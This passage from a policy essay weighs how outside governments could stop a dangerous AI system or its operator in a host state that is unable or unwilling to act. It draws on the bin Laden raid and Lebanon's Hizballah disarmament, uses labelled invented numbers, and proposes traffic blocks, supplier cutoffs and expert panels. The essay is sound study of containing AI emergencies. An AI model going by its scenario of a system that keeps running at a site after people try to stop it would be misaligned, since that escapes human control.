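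The United States only had to decide whether a warning to Pakistan was too likely to leak, not whether Pakistan was sheltering bin Laden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing bin Laden would have done 100 units of harm and the diplomatic damage from a secret raid would have done 10. Telling Pakistan would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below 10%. A single disloyal officer could have warned bin Laden, so the United States might have kept the raid secret even if it had completely trusted Pakistan's leaders.

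The Americans were also unsure whether bin Laden was at the compound. Panetta's aides put the probability at 60% to 80%, according to The Daily Beast (2011). Panetta told President Obama that he would have favoured a delay if it could have produced better intelligence, but that the compound's security made this unlikely.

Long afterwards, it was still unclear whether anyone in authority in Pakistan had known about bin Laden. Panetta thought somebody must have wondered about bin Laden's compound, which was the largest in the area and had 18-foot walls, but Naharnet reports that he admitted he had no hard evidence. A Pakistani commission blamed incompetence for the nine years bin Laden spent in the country and said it lacked the evidence to assert government complicity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaked Pakistan report faults government for failing to find Bin Laden* (2013). But the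 commission did not rule complicity out, and Brookings quotes its view that the main intelligence agency was guilty of barely believable incompetence or, at worst, "a grave complicity" at levels of command the commission could not identify.

The raid worked because the target was one man at one address and the United States had forces next door in Afghanistan. IOL's *US did not trust Pakistan* (2011) reports that Pakistan's foreign ministry criticised it as unauthorised. If Pakistani troops had reached the compound in time, two nuclear-armed states might have exchanged fire. The legality of such force is disputed, and a secret raid on a data centre would carry similar risks without stopping copies of the system running elsewhere.

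### Measures that suit both explanations

Less violent measures can also work without settling whether the host state is unable or unwilling. In the hospital example, the outside government could ask internet carriers outside the host state to block the data centre's traffic for six hours. Suppose this would do 10 in harm to the centre's innocent customers. If the block stopped the attack whether or not the host state was sheltering the operator, the outside government would only have to consider whether the alarm was real. If the chance of that was 50%, the block would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 20 in harm, which it could do from the third hour. Coercion would not be worthwhile for another 20 hours.

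A step that officials can reverse does less damage if they are wrong, but some of its effects may be permanent. A six-hour block could harm patients at a clinic that keeps its records in the same building, or cut off engineers elsewhere who are trying to stop the system. Temporary measures also tend to last. Israel kept up its sea and air blockade of Lebanon until early September 2006, about three weeks after the fighting stopped. An automatic expiry date would at least force officials to decide again.

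Operators and suppliers outside the host state can sometimes act without its help, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its two models and as Thailand did when it cut off the compounds in Myanmar. In an AI emergency, a foreign supplier could also suspend software or network services that the site needs.

This works best when the site depends on outsiders. A data centre with its own generators and a complete copy of the AI model may need nothing from abroad for some time. The host state may also object that foreign companies are deciding which parts of its economy can operate. If it then buys from suppliers in friendlier countries, outside governments will have less influence in the next emergency.

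Another option is to offer help with a deadline and state in advance the consequences of missing it. This is hard to carry out, as the case of Lebanon shows. Under a 2024 ceasefire, the Lebanese army was to disarm Hizballah while the United States and France monitored its progress. The army planned to finish south of the Litani River by the end of 2025, but most of the wider plan had no defined timetable, according to the Washington Institute. In January 2026 the army said it had largely completed the southern phase, although it could not reach some places.

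On 26 June 2026, after the new war had begun, Israel, Lebanon and the United States agreed on a more gradual plan. The Lebanese army would take over a few pilot zones, and Israeli troops would withdraw in stages as the removal of Hizballah's weapons was verified. The Middle East Institute writes that the zones would go to vetted, highly qualified Lebanese units. This makes sense under either explanation, because better-trained soldiers make up for weakness and vetting reduces the risk of disloyalty.

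In July the plan still had no timeline and no agreed third party to verify disarmament, according to an interviewee in Asharq Al-Awsat's *First Test of US-Backed ‘Pilot Zones’ in South Lebanon Lays Bare Difficulties* (2026). He warned that disarming Hizballah by force could cause a civil war. By mid-November nobody had certified any of the first zones, according to a Washington Institute assessment cited in Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*.

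Israeli officials believe the Lebanese army is failing to act because it fears Hizballah or because some of its people are cooperating with the group. i24NEWS's *Israel frustrated as Lebanese army fails to dismantle Hezbollah infrastructure* (2026) comments that "the result, either way, is the same." This is true for people living under the rockets, but the remedies differ. A frightened army needs reinforcements and political backing, while an army with collaborators needs to find and remove them.

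The Lebanese army disputes the accusation. In Yeni Şafak's *Lebanese army rejects Israeli claims over Hezbollah disarmament*, the army says its soldiers entered a Hizballah facility at Kfarra in December 2025 but stopped work on 16 March because Israel had threatened to strike the site. The ceasefire monitoring committee had requested the pause. The army says it resumed work on 15 August and closed the facility on 16 October. Israel says Hizballah had kept using the site and moved weapons out of it.

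If the army's account is right, Israel's threats caused part of the delay that Israel blamed on the army. An outside government that sets a deadline should therefore extend it by however long its own actions prevent the work. It should also take partial progress into account. In October, Lebanese security forces intercepted about 780 kilograms of explosives that Hizballah admitted were its own, and 13 Hizballah members faced charges by the end of the month. But the cabinet could not agree to send the case to a higher court. The government seems willing to challenge Hizballah up to a point but afraid to go further.

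### Who should judge

The victim can decide fastest but is also the most likely to be biased, since it is angry or frightened and may already distrust the host state. In 2006 Israel decided within a day. Its own commission later harshly criticized that decision, which shows that a victim can examine its mistakes honestly. But the commission took more than seven months to publish its interim findings and over sixteen to finish, so its criticism could only help with future decisions.

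A group of states may correct for one member's fears, but how well it does this depends on its voting rule. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate after a possible attack. In the model, a four-member coalition that needs only two votes would retaliate against a real attack about 92% of the time, on average across 13 sets of assumptions about how well its members judge. Requiring fewer votes makes the threat of retaliation more credible but also makes mistaken retaliation more likely.

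The same trade-off applies to a claim of inability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four states each judge whether the host state is sheltering or unable. Each is right 80% of the time in either case, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to coerce | Chance of coercing a sheltering state | Chance of coercing an unable state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 18% |
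| 3 | 82% | 3% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.2% |

Requiring three votes would protect unable states fairly well without letting most sheltering ones escape. But allies often share intelligence, and if all four states rely on the same intercepted call, their votes are worth little more than one. Governments also vote according to their alliances. On the UN Security Council, several members accuse Hizballah of dragging Lebanon into the 2026 war, while Russia mainly criticises Israel.

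Groups can also be slow to decide. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1701 on 11 August 2006, 30 days after the war began. A small coalition could vote within hours if its members had agreed beforehand on what evidence they would share and who could vote for each government. But the host state would have reason to complain if it had no say in choosing the members.

A panel of experts should be less biased, but expertise is not enough if the findings come too late. On the day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1701, the UN Human Rights Council decided to send an urgent commission of inquiry to Lebanon. Its president named three members on 1 September, and they began work ten days later. They visited Lebanon twice and issued their report on 23 November, 104 days after the decision to send them. This was fast for an inquiry of its kind, but the fighting had ended more than three months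 earlier.

The commission's mandate covered Israel's conduct in Lebanon but not Hizballah's attacks on Israel. Its members acknowledged that an impartial inquiry would have to consider all sides, but said they had no authority to widen their mandate. The political bias came from the governments that chose the questions, so even impartial experts could have produced only a one-sided report.

A panel for AI emergencies would therefore need its members, mandate and right of entry in place before anything went wrong. It should answer narrow technical questions, such as whether a system is still running at a named site and whether the staff there can stop it. Governments would still have to judge why the host state had not acted.

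Neutral observers also need protection. In June 2026 the UN secretary-general proposed three possible forces, ranging from about 1,980 to 5,525 uniformed personnel, to follow the peacekeepers leaving Lebanon at the end of the year. Even the largest would include only 350 unarmed observers, and most of the rest would be armed troops. Inspecting a data centre would take far fewer people, but a panel's technical knowledge would not make it safe to enter a site held by a hostile militia.

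Each of the three kinds of judge could make a different decision. The victim could take reversible steps, such as blocking traffic, for 24 hours while the panel checked the facts. Only a vote by a group of states could then extend those steps or add sanctions. The host state would have a chance to answer before the steps became lasting, and the victim would not have to wait for a committee while its hospitals were under attack. However, a powerful victim might ignore the time limit, and one of the host state's allies might try to block the vote.
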